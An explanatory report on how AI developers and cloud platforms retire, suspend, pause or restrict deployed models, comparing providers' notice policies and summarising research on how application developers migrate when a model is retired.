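# Commitments to keep deployed AI systems available, and what they mean for retiring or pausing a model

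## What it means to withdraw, retire or pause a deployed AI system

An AI system is deployed once people outside the team that built it can use it. Many commercial systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are hosted models, meaning they run on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and customers send them requests over the internet. Whoever controls the servers can cut off access. Withdrawal is the general term for any such loss of access, whether planned or sudden, temporary or permanent.

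Developers regularly withdraw models, often for routine reasons. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires old Claude models to free capacity for new releases. Developers may also withdraw a model because of a safety fault, a government order or a dispute with a customer.

Customers have little say in when a hosted model is retired. A programmer can keep an old version of a software library (a package of ready-made code) on her own disk for as long as she likes, but a retired hosted model "cannot be pinned and kept" (Kim, 2026, *When the Model Retires*). Every request to it fails from the shutdown date.

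### From the developer to the claims desk

Few organisations build an AI product alone. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which "upstream" organisations supply what "downstream" ones need. Chip makers such as NVIDIA are far upstream. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent out computers containing those chips, model developers train and run models on them, software companies build applications on the models, and businesses and consumers use the applications. The researchers started from 36 model developers, searched public documents, and found about 9,700 organisations with some tie to the network. Their map omits private deals, so it can show that one company depends on another but not what their contract allows.

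One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and provides the application, though it may rent the servers from a cloud company, as *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes. A person using ChatGPT therefore deals directly with the developer, while other users are separated from the developer by several contracts.

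Suppose an insurer has bought a claims assistant from a software company. When a claims handler opens a file on a burst pipe, the assistant sends the policy, the customer's account and the plumber's estimate to a hosted model, which returns a summary and a draft letter. The software company reaches the model through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud platform on which AWS offers models from many developers, and has no contract with the model's developer for this use. The policyholder waiting for money has probably never heard of most of these companies.

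Any of them can break the connection. The developer can retire the model. The cloud platform can drop the model from its catalogue or close the software company's account. The software company can discontinue the assistant or move it to another model. The insurer can also switch the assistant off, which is the only one of these decisions it controls.

A developer can also stop supplying a model to one customer while still selling it to everyone else, so that people who use the model through that customer's product lose access to it there. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it meant to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool, and proposed 12 November as the cutoff. It wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned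 Grok Build access to its models* (2026), OpenAI instead extended Cursor's access and then, on 2 December, announced a new agreement with SpaceX.

When a model becomes unavailable, another often can't replace it at once. Software companies write their instructions around how one model behaves, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that such applications may be costly to "transplant". The insurer's supplier may have spent months checking how one model reads repair estimates. A different model might read them better on average but still get wrong cases the old one got right. Dependence here means that a user or organisation would suffer real loss if the model became unavailable.

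### Models that nobody can recall

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Some developers publish these weights. Anyone with a copy of such an open-weight model and suitable hardware can keep running it, whatever the developer later decides.

An insurer that runs its own copy of one of Meta's Llama models can keep using it whatever Meta decides. But Meta also cannot take the model back from anyone else who has a copy, even if it turns out to be dangerous. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, left open models out of their plan for responding to AI incidents because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, similarly treats controls run by a platform as less effective when models are deployed locally or with open weights.

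Published weights do not guarantee continued service, though. Many organisations use open-weight models through a host, and hosts retire them like any other model. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* records that the company removed the largest Llama 3.1 model from two American regions of Bedrock on 7 July 2026, and it lists further models from Meta, Mistral AI, DeepSeek and Qwen for removal on 30 March 2027. After removal, requests fail as they would for a closed model. Unlike with a closed model, the customer can take the same weights to another host, or run them itself on rented servers if it has the staff and money.

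### One model from release to retirement

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has been through the whole sequence on Anthropic's own service. AWS announced on 29 September 2025 that customers could use it (*Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now in Amazon Bedrock*, 2025). For the next year Anthropic classed it as "active", meaning fully supported and recommended.

Anthropic deprecated it on 30 September 2026. Deprecating a model means announcing that it will be retired. A deprecated model still works, but the developer has set an end date and named a replacement, in this case Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic retired the model on 30 November 2026, after 61 days' notice. Software that still requests the old model from Anthropic's service now gets a 404 error, the code a web browser shows for a missing page.

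Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still running on Bedrock. AWS moved it into the "Legacy" state on 8 October 2026 and has set its end of life for 8 April 2027, more than four months after Anthropic's retirement date. From 8 January customers should expect to pay a higher price, which Anthropic will set. If the insurer's assistant uses the model through Bedrock, it still worked on 1 December, when a competitor's assistant that called Anthropic directly had stopped working unless somebody had updated it.

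Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, follows Anthropic's retirement dates, so access to the same model ends months apart there and on Bedrock, even though both services are offered through AWS. The term "legacy" also has different meanings. Anthropic uses it for a model that gets no more updates and might be deprecated in the future. On Bedrock, a Legacy model already faces retirement, new customers cannot adopt it, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. An insurer that kept the old model only as a standby could lose access under that 15-day rule.

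A cloud platform does not always give its customers extra time before a model is retired. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, AWS's *Model lifecycle* adopts OpenAI's own retirement terms, including the exceptions for safety and compliance.

Retirement ends general access to a model but does not necessarily destroy it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models. AWS allows for private arrangements between a customer and a developer after a model's end of life, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. A company can also retire a model from one product at a time. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that the company removed GPT-4o from the last ChatGPT plans that offered it after 3 April 2026 but kept it available to software developers.

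### Replacement, suspension and pause

A customer can lose a model without seeing an error. Each request names a model, using either the name of a fixed version, called a snapshot, or an alias, which is a label that the developer points at a snapshot. For example, OpenAI pointed the alias `gpt-4-turbo-preview` at a version from January 2024. When a developer moves an alias to a newer snapshot, requests that use the alias go to the new model. The insurer's assistant would go on producing letters, and the first sign of the change might be a handler noticing that it had started to interpret an exclusion clause differently.

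Willison (2025) reported on his weblog that when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, existing conversations with GPT-4o and several other models reopened in GPT-5, with no deprecation period. OpenAI had announced the switch. It brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days.

Suspension is a temporary loss of access, usually at short notice. Anthropic suspended customers' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 because, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had no other way to comply with a government order. Anthropic now lists both models as active again.

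A pause is a deliberate temporary halt, for safety reasons, to training, internal use or customer access. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. Customers may not notice a training pause, because the models they use are already finished. A pause in internal use stops the developer's own staff from working with a model. To the insurer, a pause in customer access looks the same as a suspension, because requests fail and nobody can say for certain when they will work again.

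### Restrictions short of shutdown

A developer that finds a fault in a deployed model has many options besides turning it off. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, call these options deployment corrections. They expected developers to need them because testing before release misses some dangers and users later find ways to extend a model, for instance by connecting it to other software so it can carry out long tasks on its own. They sort the options into five classes, which the right-hand column below applies to the insurer.

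| Class | What the developer can do | Possible effect on the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block particular users or groups, or admit only an approved list | None, unless the software company's account is blocked or left off the list |
| Access frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts, of calls to other software, of users or of applications | Claims pile up after a storm |
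| Capability or feature restrictions | Shorten the text the model can take in at once, filter its outputs, or limit customisation and independent action | Long claim files no longer fit |
| Use case restrictions | Ban high-stakes uses, cut off tools such as web browsing, or offer a narrower version | The assistant may summarise claims but not recommend a decision |
| Shutdown | Pull the model from the market, cut the power to its servers, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review approves | The assistant stops |

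Developers can combine these measures, and they can set some to trigger automatically when a harm would unfold too fast for a person to step in. Shutdown can range from removing a model from the market, which the developer can quickly reverse, to destroying every copy of the weights, which it cannot undo.

For anyone who depends on a model, the approved list matters most, because it lets a developer restrict nearly everyone and still keep a few customers running. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate its use and limits with two hypothetical incidents. In one, criminals and political operatives misuse a model that can act on its own for long stretches. The developer cuts the number of prompts allowed per hour but exempts pre-approved customers in fields such as emergency services and energy. In the other, attackers use a leaked model to defeat the safety filters on a stronger hosted model. The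 developer considers keeping approved customers online but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It withdraws the hosted model from everyone and helps safety-critical customers fall back on weaker systems or human operators. An ordinary insurer would probably not be on the approved list in either case.

### Continuity against the ability to withdraw

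Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made things up, after three days. These early shutdowns were easy because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, neither system had been available long enough for much to depend on it. They worried that companies would grow less willing to withdraw a model once many applications relied on it, and that customers, shareholders and possibly regulators would oppose any restriction.

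Two failed early products are weak evidence for that prediction. The suspension of Fable 5 does not test it, because the rollout had begun only three days earlier, on 9 June, according to the Estonian news report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee, 2026). Shutting down a model that thousands of businesses have used for a year is a harder case, because the shutdown can itself do harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries it could lead to deaths or large economic losses.

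People who depend on a model and people it might endanger want different things from its developer, though they are often the same people. The insurer wants a retirement date it can plan around and a guarantee that the assistant will not be withdrawn in the week after a flood. But if the same model is helping attackers break into hospitals, the public, including the insurer's policyholders, needs the developer to be able to withdraw it the same day. An unconditional promise to keep the model running would help the insurer plan but obstruct an emergency shutdown.

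OpenAI's minimum notice periods apply unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. This exception leaves the developer free to act, but the insurer loses its protection when it has no time to prepare for a sudden change. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the two sides agree beforehand on contracts that let the developer restrict the model but also require a fallback, which might be an older model, ordinary software or people. For the insurer, a fallback to people only works if enough of its claims handlers can still do the job without the assistant.

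## Notice periods and minimum operating periods in developers' policies

Developers and cloud platforms publish their retirement policies in technical documentation, the only place an insurer is likely to find a retirement date it can plan around. Most of these policies offer a notice period, a minimum operating period or both. A notice period is a promise to announce a retirement at least a set time before it happens, such as 60 days. A minimum operating period is a promise not to retire the model for at least a set time, such as a year, after its release or a contract date.

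Neither a notice period nor a minimum operating period is much use without the other. If the developer promises only notice, the insurer knows how long it will have to react, but the notice could arrive the day after it finishes installing the assistant. A minimum operating period alone lets the insurer rely on the model until a certain date, after which the developer could withdraw it without warning.

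Providers also publish retirement dates that they do not promise to keep. Anthropic gives most of its current models a "not sooner than" date, but lists it under the heading "Tentative retirement date", so it is not a firm minimum operating period. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest dates on which Google might shut models down, and Google announces the actual dates later. These dates are a reasonable guide to when customers should start preparing.

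### Six providers compared

The table covers three developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and three companies whose platforms host other developers' models (Microsoft, AWS and Databricks). Microsoft and AWS are general cloud companies, and Databricks sells a platform for storing and analysing business data. The entries come from the providers' own policies, including Microsoft's as of May 2026 and Databricks' *AI models maintenance policy*. AWS has two rows because it changed its terms for models launched from 7 September 2026.

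| Provider | Notice before retirement | Minimum operating period | Previews | Paid extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants and image models | None stated | Can be as short as 2 weeks | Dedicated capacity after shutdown "in some cases" |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Tentative "not sooner than" date, about a year after release | No stated minimum | None offered |
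| Google | "Advance notice" of no stated length | Earliest possible date, for some models only | No separate rule | None offered |
| Microsoft | 60 days' reminder of a date set at launch | 18 months, or less where the schedule shows it | 30 days | None; dates cannot be extended |
| AWS, older models | 6 months | 12 months | No separate rule | Higher price late in the notice period; private deals afterwards |
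| AWS, newer models | 6 months or 45 days | Date on the model's information card, where applicable | No separate rule | Private deals only |
| Databricks | 30 or 90 days | None stated | No separate rule | None offered |

OpenAI promises long notice but no minimum operating period. It released its image model gpt-image-2 in April 2026 and plans to shut it down on 10 February 2027, less than ten months later. Microsoft roughly does the reverse, offering a minimum operating period but shorter notice. Customers can look up a model's retirement date on the day it launches, and Microsoft emails them a reminder 60 days before that date. AWS's terms for older models were the most generous overall, guaranteeing a year of availability and six months' notice, but AWS no longer offers them on new models.

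### What customers received in practice

Anthropic has given at least its minimum of 60 days' notice for all eleven retirement announcements it lists between September 2024 and November 2026. It sometimes gave much more, such as 189 days for Claude Opus 3. But it gave only 60 to 62 days in each of the six announcements since December 2025, so customers should now expect about 60 days.

A "not sooner than" date protects users only until it passes. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its date on 15 October 2026 and is still active with no retirement date, so anyone using it now has only the 60-day notice period to rely on. The notice period can also run before the earliest retirement date. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 June 2026 and retired it on 5 August, exactly a year after the date in the model's version name.

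OpenAI's record is less consistent. According to its current list, OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for software developers on 14 January 2027, 92 days later. These were general-purpose models, not the chat, coding or research variants that OpenAI gives as examples of its three-month class. Unless OpenAI was using its exception for safety or compliance, which it has not said, it gave about half the notice its policy requires. However, it tends to give previews more notice than the policy suggests. GPT-4.5 Preview, for example, got 91 days.

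AWS also gave less notice than its stated minimum in some regions. It promises at least six months between the announcement and the end of an older model, but it moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet into its Legacy state in London and Mumbai on 10 October 2026 and set the end for 13 November, 34 days later. For other old Claude models, the gap was 31 days in São Paulo and 43 in Canada. AWS had ended some of these models earlier in other regions, so an attentive customer might have expected these retirements.

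### Did OpenAI's October 2026 shutdown happen on time?

On 22 April 2026 OpenAI gave 184 days' notice that it would shut down eleven model versions on 23 October, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1, together with customised versions of several models. It scheduled another batch, mostly previews and specialised variants, to shut down on 23 July. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the email to customers, in which OpenAI said it wanted to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model.

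In August, OpenAI recorded the July batch as shut down on schedule. The October batch was probably shut down on schedule too, but the evidence is indirect. By mid-November, OpenAI had removed all eleven versions from its list of upcoming shutdowns. The list still included two later versions of GPT-4o but not the May 2024 version, which belonged to the October batch.

OpenAI's lists contain errors, though, so a missing name is weak evidence. In August, OpenAI listed one preview of GPT-4 twice, once as shut down in March 2026 and once as due to shut down in October. It also listed a speech model as shut down on 23 July, but its November list showed the same version as usable until 6 January 2027. Customers can check whether a model is still running by sending it a request.

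### Retirement dates that move

Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how a provisional shutdown date can lead customers to prepare too early or too late. In June 2026 Google gave 16 October as the earliest possible shutdown date. On 18 September it restricted the 2.5 models to people who had used them before, but said that the models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". On 2 November Google announced that it would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to another model from 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party copy of Google's announcements. A customer that had prepared for 16 October was more than six weeks early, while one that had put off the work in September had 29 days to complete it.

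A host can also retire a model before its developer does. Databricks ended its own access to Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 October, two months before Google did.

When Google publishes no date, customers have even less information about how long a model will remain available. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a stable model on 13 August 2026, at an introductory price that was supposed to last until 31 December. On 8 October, 56 days later, it announced that it had deprecated the model and was already sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October, describing it as its most capable model, and plans to replace it on 15 December, after 63 days. Releasebot dates the announcement of the replacement to 1 December, two weeks before the planned change.

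Google announces a retirement date for a model on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, once the next stable version is out. It blocks new access to the old model one month before the retirement date.

Microsoft's dates are firmer because it sets them at launch, but its schedule can conflict with a developer's. In June 2026 Microsoft listed Claude Opus 4.7 for retirement on 6 April 2027. Anthropic's earliest retirement date for the model is 16 April 2027, and Anthropic says its dates apply on Microsoft's platform, so a careful customer would plan for 6 April.

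### Replacement instead of an error

In most of its recent retirements, Google has redirected requests for the old model to a newer one, at the newer model's price, instead of returning errors. This protects customers that want any working model, but it doesn't give a customer such as an insurer time to check the replacement. Software may also stop working after the switch. Google warned Gemini 2.5 Pro users that the replacement no longer accepts some settings their programs might send.

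When a developer gives less notice of a retirement than Databricks owes its customers, Databricks tries to redirect requests to a similar model for the rest of the notice period. For example, if the developer gives two weeks' notice and Databricks owes 30 days, the redirection would last about two weeks. Databricks does this only if the replacement costs the same and works with the same software. It describes this as giving customers the full transition time, but they spend part of that time on a different model.

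When Microsoft retires a model, it moves ordinary deployments to a replacement by default. Many customers can turn this off, in which case the deployment stops working on the retirement date. An insurer may well prefer that, because its staff will notice if the assistant stops working but may not notice if a replacement model that nobody has checked misreads an exclusion clause.

### The insurer's calendar

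Suppose the insurer needs 112 days to change models. The software company spends two weeks adapting its instructions, and testing on old claims takes six. Claims handlers then compare drafts from both models for four weeks, and compliance review and rollout take another four. Whether it can finish before the old model disappears depends on the notice it gets:

| Notice | Days | Result for a 112-day process |
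|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October 2026 batch | 184 | 72 days to spare |
| OpenAI's notice for GPT-4.1 | 92 | 20 days too long |
| Anthropic's minimum | 60 | 52 days too long |
| AWS's shorter class for newer models | 45 | 67 days too long |
| Databricks' shorter period | 30 | 82 days too long |

To keep the assistant running with only 60 days' notice, the insurer has to start replacing the model at least 52 days before the notice arrives. The insurer cannot predict that date, but a minimum operating period gives it a safe deadline. If a provider guarantees a model for 365 days from release, the insurer should begin replacing it by day 253. An insurer that adopted the model on release day would spend the first 112 days checking it, leaving 141 days of ordinary use before the next change began. With an 18-month life, or about 548 days, it would have 324 days of ordinary use. Gemini 3.7 Flash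 would have become unavailable before the insurer finished its initial checks.

The insurer gets somewhat less notice than the developer gives, because it is not the developer's customer and hears from the software company instead. Anthropic emails organisations that use the model through its own service and tells those on cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them. If the software company takes two weeks to pass on a 60-day notice, the insurer has 46 days left.

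The insurer also needs a replacement to test. Microsoft fixes the retirement date at launch but names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before that date, because it says an earlier choice could be out of date by the time customers move. Microsoft's policy lets customers on its ordinary shared service try the replacement about 90 days before the old model retires, but customers who have reserved computing capacity in a particular region may get about 30 days. If the insurer waits for the official replacement, even 90 days is 22 days too few. It could start earlier with a different model, but it might then have to migrate a second time. OpenAI gave users of its Sora 2 video models 184 days' notice in March 2026 but recommended no replacement.

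### Paying for more time

AWS's "public extended access" falls within the six-month notice period, so it doesn't postpone a model's retirement. For older models, AWS lets the developer raise the price after at least three months of notice. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a post on a personal blog, gives the extended price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text that developers charge for. A claim file of 20,000 tokens that produced a letter of 1,000 would cost 15 cents, or $1,500 for 10,000 claims. That would matter little to an insurer, but a company that processes huge volumes of text might have to switch models before the retirement date.

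A customer that needs a model after its retirement date has to negotiate either dedicated capacity from OpenAI or a private arrangement with the developer of a model on AWS. Neither OpenAI nor AWS publishes a price or says who qualifies, so the customer cannot plan on either option until it has a signed agreement.

Some customers keep access to a model for longer because of what they bought earlier. Databricks kept Llama 4 Maverick available until 9 June 2026 for customers who had reserved capacity, three months after withdrawing it from those who paid by use. Microsoft plans to let customers run customised versions of GPT-4.1 until October 2027, a year after the ordinary model's scheduled retirement. OpenAI retires customised versions on the same day as the model they are based on.

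### Can the provider change its promise?

OpenAI states its notice periods as minimums, and Microsoft calls its terms "commitments". But the policies offer no compensation if a developer retires a model early, and whether customers can enforce them depends on their contracts.

Providers also change their notice policies. In August 2026 OpenAI had no separate notice period for image models, and it had recently given users of three such models 182 days' notice. By November it had put image models in the class that gets three months' notice, and on 10 November it gave users of gpt-image-2 92 days. Those users had built on the model before the change. AWS handled its own revision better by applying the new terms only to models launched after a stated date.

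Microsoft has changed its terms too. In July 2025 it promised only that it would not retire a generally available model sooner than 365 days after launch. By May 2026 it was setting a retirement date 18 months ahead. But a month later, its schedule listed only about 12 months for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Microsoft's policy allows shorter periods if the schedule lists them, so customers have to check the schedule for each model.

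None of the model policies protects a customer if the platform closes. On 1 July 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that on 30 July it would close GitHub Models, a service that let programmers use models from several developers. Every customer lost access after 29 days' notice, whatever the developers had promised about their models. GitHub scheduled two "brownouts", short deliberate interruptions, on 16 and 23 July. A company that had missed the announcement could learn of the closure from the first, two weeks before it happened.

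Safety exceptions also vary. Under its policy, Microsoft can retire a model on shorter notice for security or compliance problems. In August, OpenAI promised to give as much notice as reasonably possible when it used its safety exception, but it had removed that promise by November. Anthropic states no exception to its 60-day notice period, but that period applies only to retirement, so the policy did not require Anthropic to give notice when it suspended Claude Fable 5.

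## What happens to applications when a model is retired

Kim searched GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, to find out how many programmers replace a model before its shutdown date. Each change they save there, called a commit, has a date and usually a short message such as "replace retired Claude model". Kim compared the commit dates with the providers' shutdown dates.

The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of them to retirements that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had announced. To study timing, Kim used the 3,933 that concerned models or services the providers had already shut down.

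Some of these matches were wrong. A commit message might mention a retired model because the programmer was moving to it from an older one, or was tidying a list of models. Two graduate researchers independently read 300 of the commits, and only 62% were judged by both to be migrations away from a retired model. Wrong matches were more common among commits from before a shutdown, which made programmers seem to migrate earlier than they did, so Kim reweighted the results.

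### Most programmers moved after the shutdown

An estimated 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval: 79% to 84%). Of these late migrations, only 9% came within a week of the shutdown, and 55% came within three months. The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement.

Popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones, and experience didn't help much either. Among the 85 projects Kim found that had been through at least two retirements, the share of migrations that were late was 73% both the first time and afterwards, although the median delay fell from 45 days to 22. With so few projects, Kim could have missed a drop of up to 13 percentage points in the share of late migrations.

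Short notice periods were followed by a rush of fixes. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1 on about 60 days' notice each. In the week after each shutdown, programmers made 25 times as many fixes as in a typical week of the previous two months. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a service for building assistants on its models, and the number of fixes only doubled.

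Few projects left the provider that had retired their model. Among migrations that named the new model, 8% went to a different provider, and another 16% added a second provider. Kim concludes that a developer would lose few customers by giving longer notice. But the same figures suggest that a developer also loses few customers by giving short notice, so it has little commercial reason to give more.

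### Does longer notice lead to earlier changes?

For Anthropic's retirements, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of migrations were late, compared with 13% for the Assistants API. Kim estimated the effect of notice with a logistic regression, which models the odds of a late migration (the number of late migrations for each one on time). The coefficient on the natural logarithm of the notice period was −1.36, so multiplying the notice period by *k* multiplies those odds by *k* to the power −1.36.

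Tripling a developer's notice from 60 days to 180 would multiply the odds of a programmer being late by 3^−1.36, or about 0.22. The odds would fall from about 8.1 (0.89 / 0.11) to about 1.8, which lowers the late share from 89% to roughly 64%. By this estimate, most programmers would still be late with six months' notice.

For a year's notice, the same calculation gives a late share of about 41%. The Assistants API's late share was far lower, so something besides notice probably helped. The Assistants API was an endpoint, an address to which programs send requests, rather than a model. Replacing it meant rewriting part of an application, while replacing a model may only mean changing a name. Kim acknowledges that the extra work may have encouraged people to plan.

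Individual retirements also fit the pattern poorly. The table shows some of them. Its late shares have not been reweighted, so the Assistants API figure differs slightly from the one above.

| Retired model or service | Days of notice | Late migrations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 181 | 59% |
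| GPT-4 Vision Preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime Preview | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Kim lists five OpenAI model retirements with 179 to 234 days' notice. Across the five, 78% of migrations were late, compared with 86% across the six Anthropic retirements, which had about a third as much notice. This difference is small, so the large effect in the regression depends heavily on the Assistants API.

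The regression result is also less certain than it looks. The regression treats the commits as thousands of separate observations, but all the commits for one retirement share the same notice period. When Kim compared 13 retirements instead, the correlation between notice and lateness was −0.53, with a p-value of 0.06, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Because Anthropic's notices were mostly shorter than OpenAI's, Kim can't fully separate the effect of notice from differences between the two companies' customers.

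Google's retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash suggests that it matters how firm a shutdown date is, as well as how far off. In early March 2026 Google postponed the shutdown from 31 March to 1 June. From February to July, migrations away from the model stayed nearly constant at 23 to 29 a week, with no rush around either date. Kim could not tell whether this was because Google had cut off access gradually or because few of these projects really depended on the model.

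Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI shut down old versions of GPT-4 and o1 on 23 October, after Kim had finished collecting data. These shutdowns allow a better test of whether advance notice is enough, because the models were widely used, whereas most of the OpenAI retirements in Kim's timing data were of previews or specialised models. OpenAI had given 184 days' notice, so if most migrations away from GPT-4 also turn out to be late, six months' notice is probably not enough on its own.

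### How many applications broke?

Kim's abstract describes late migrations as happening "after the application had started failing", but the hand-checked commits do not support this for most of them. Among genuine late migrations, the two readers classed 40% as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying of model lists. If 82% of migrations were late and 40% of those were repairs, about a third of all migrations were late repairs.

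That third is a rough figure. Some programmers may have fixed a broken application without saying so in the commit message. The readers also saw equal numbers of commits for each provider, although Anthropic's retirements account for about half of the total. They found signs of breakage in 63% of genuine late migrations from Anthropic models, 29% from Google's and 19% from OpenAI's. If the 40% is a simple count from that sample, the true share is probably higher.

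On the other hand, a programmer who stopped using a model in time but deleted its name only months later counts as late. Projects that broke and were never repaired don't appear in the data.

In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, or 8%, the readers found that the application had failed without anyone noticing. Programmers often write code that catches an error and shows the user something more polite, and in these applications that code hid the retirement. Some returned an apology or an empty result, and one that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If an insurer's claims assistant failed this way, an employee might see a blank summary and assume there was nothing to report.

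Companies may also behave differently from the projects on GitHub, many of which have no paying customers. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which makes customer-service software, began looking for a replacement for Claude 3 Haiku before it lost access. Verint's question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month, so an outage would have been costly. But one well-run migration doesn't show that companies usually migrate on time, and a company that missed a deadline would be less likely to publish a paper about it.

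### How much work a migration takes

In code, most migrations are small. Kim sorted applications by how they used the model and measured the median change:

| Type of application | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts to a model | 2 | 6 |
| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieves documents for the model to read | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

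A fine-tuned model, which a customer has trained further on its own examples, takes the most work to replace because that training must be repeated on a new model. The table's figure for these applications is based on only 62 migrations. Among the hand-checked migrations, all three of the more complex types of application needed between 224 and 411 added lines, so the gap between simple and complex applications is more certain than the exact figures.

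Many programmers made the work harder than necessary. In 94% of migrations they had to edit the program itself, because they had written the model's name into it instead of keeping it in a settings file. About a quarter had to change three or more files.

Line counts don't include testing, which can take much longer than the edit. In the insurer's 112-day schedule, the software company spends only two weeks adapting its instructions. Few programmers on GitHub seem to do much testing. 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned a set of tests, and 11% of the changes added any kind of check.

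Tursio, a company whose software turns plain-English questions into database searches, had to switch models twice in quick succession. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that it first moved from GPT-4-32k to GPT-4.5 Preview, which OpenAI deprecated with three months' notice. The first migration took a couple of months. Tursio then built a set of 110 test questions and a standard procedure, which cut migration time to a couple of weeks.

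Tursio's old instructions passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but 98% of tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5 Preview. GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally, so it left out steps that the older model had inferred, such as sorting results by date when a user asked about "the last three months". After Tursio spelled these steps out, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

### A better model can still get old cases wrong

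In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured what an upgrade changes by asking GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 test questions, 50 times each. They counted a model as reliably better or worse on a question only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. The average score on hard maths problems rose from 45.7% with GPT-5.4 to 53.0% with GPT-5.5. The newer model was reliably better on 17% of these problems but reliably worse on 6%.

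Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so results on an ordinary workload might change less. A customer could also easily miss these changes. Xu and Wu found 457 reliable changes across all their comparisons, and they could not have established any of them by asking each model each question only once. An insurer that runs each old claim through both models once can compare their average performance, but it can't be sure which kinds of claim the new model handles worse.

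Some of the damage affects only the answer's format. On an instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking. When Xu and Wu ignored superficial formatting differences, the gap shrank to 0.04 points. A stray heading might not bother a claims handler reading a letter, but it could break a program that expects the repair cost in a particular place.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) tried 25 prompts on seven Claude models and saw similar problems. Some newer models returned empty data files where an older one had filled them in, and one wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python. They ran each prompt by hand only three to five times, so their results show what can go wrong but not how often.

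The same replacement model can help one application and harm another. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with those of human judges. On one dataset, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% under one set of instructions, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under another.

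With the first set of instructions, GPT-4o Mini was right and GPT-5 Mini was wrong on 28% of all cases, so the new model lost nearly half of the old one's correct grades. Yu and colleagues describe the 28% as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades, but agreement fell too far for that to be possible, so it must be a share of all cases.

Smaller updates can be much safer. When Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026, the equivalent loss was 2.3%.

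A customer would want to know in advance which answers a new model will get wrong. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs, such as low confidence or a large change in the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, in small open-weight models. No single sign worked best for every task and update. They suggest sending risky cases back to the old model, but a customer can't do that once the developer has retired it.

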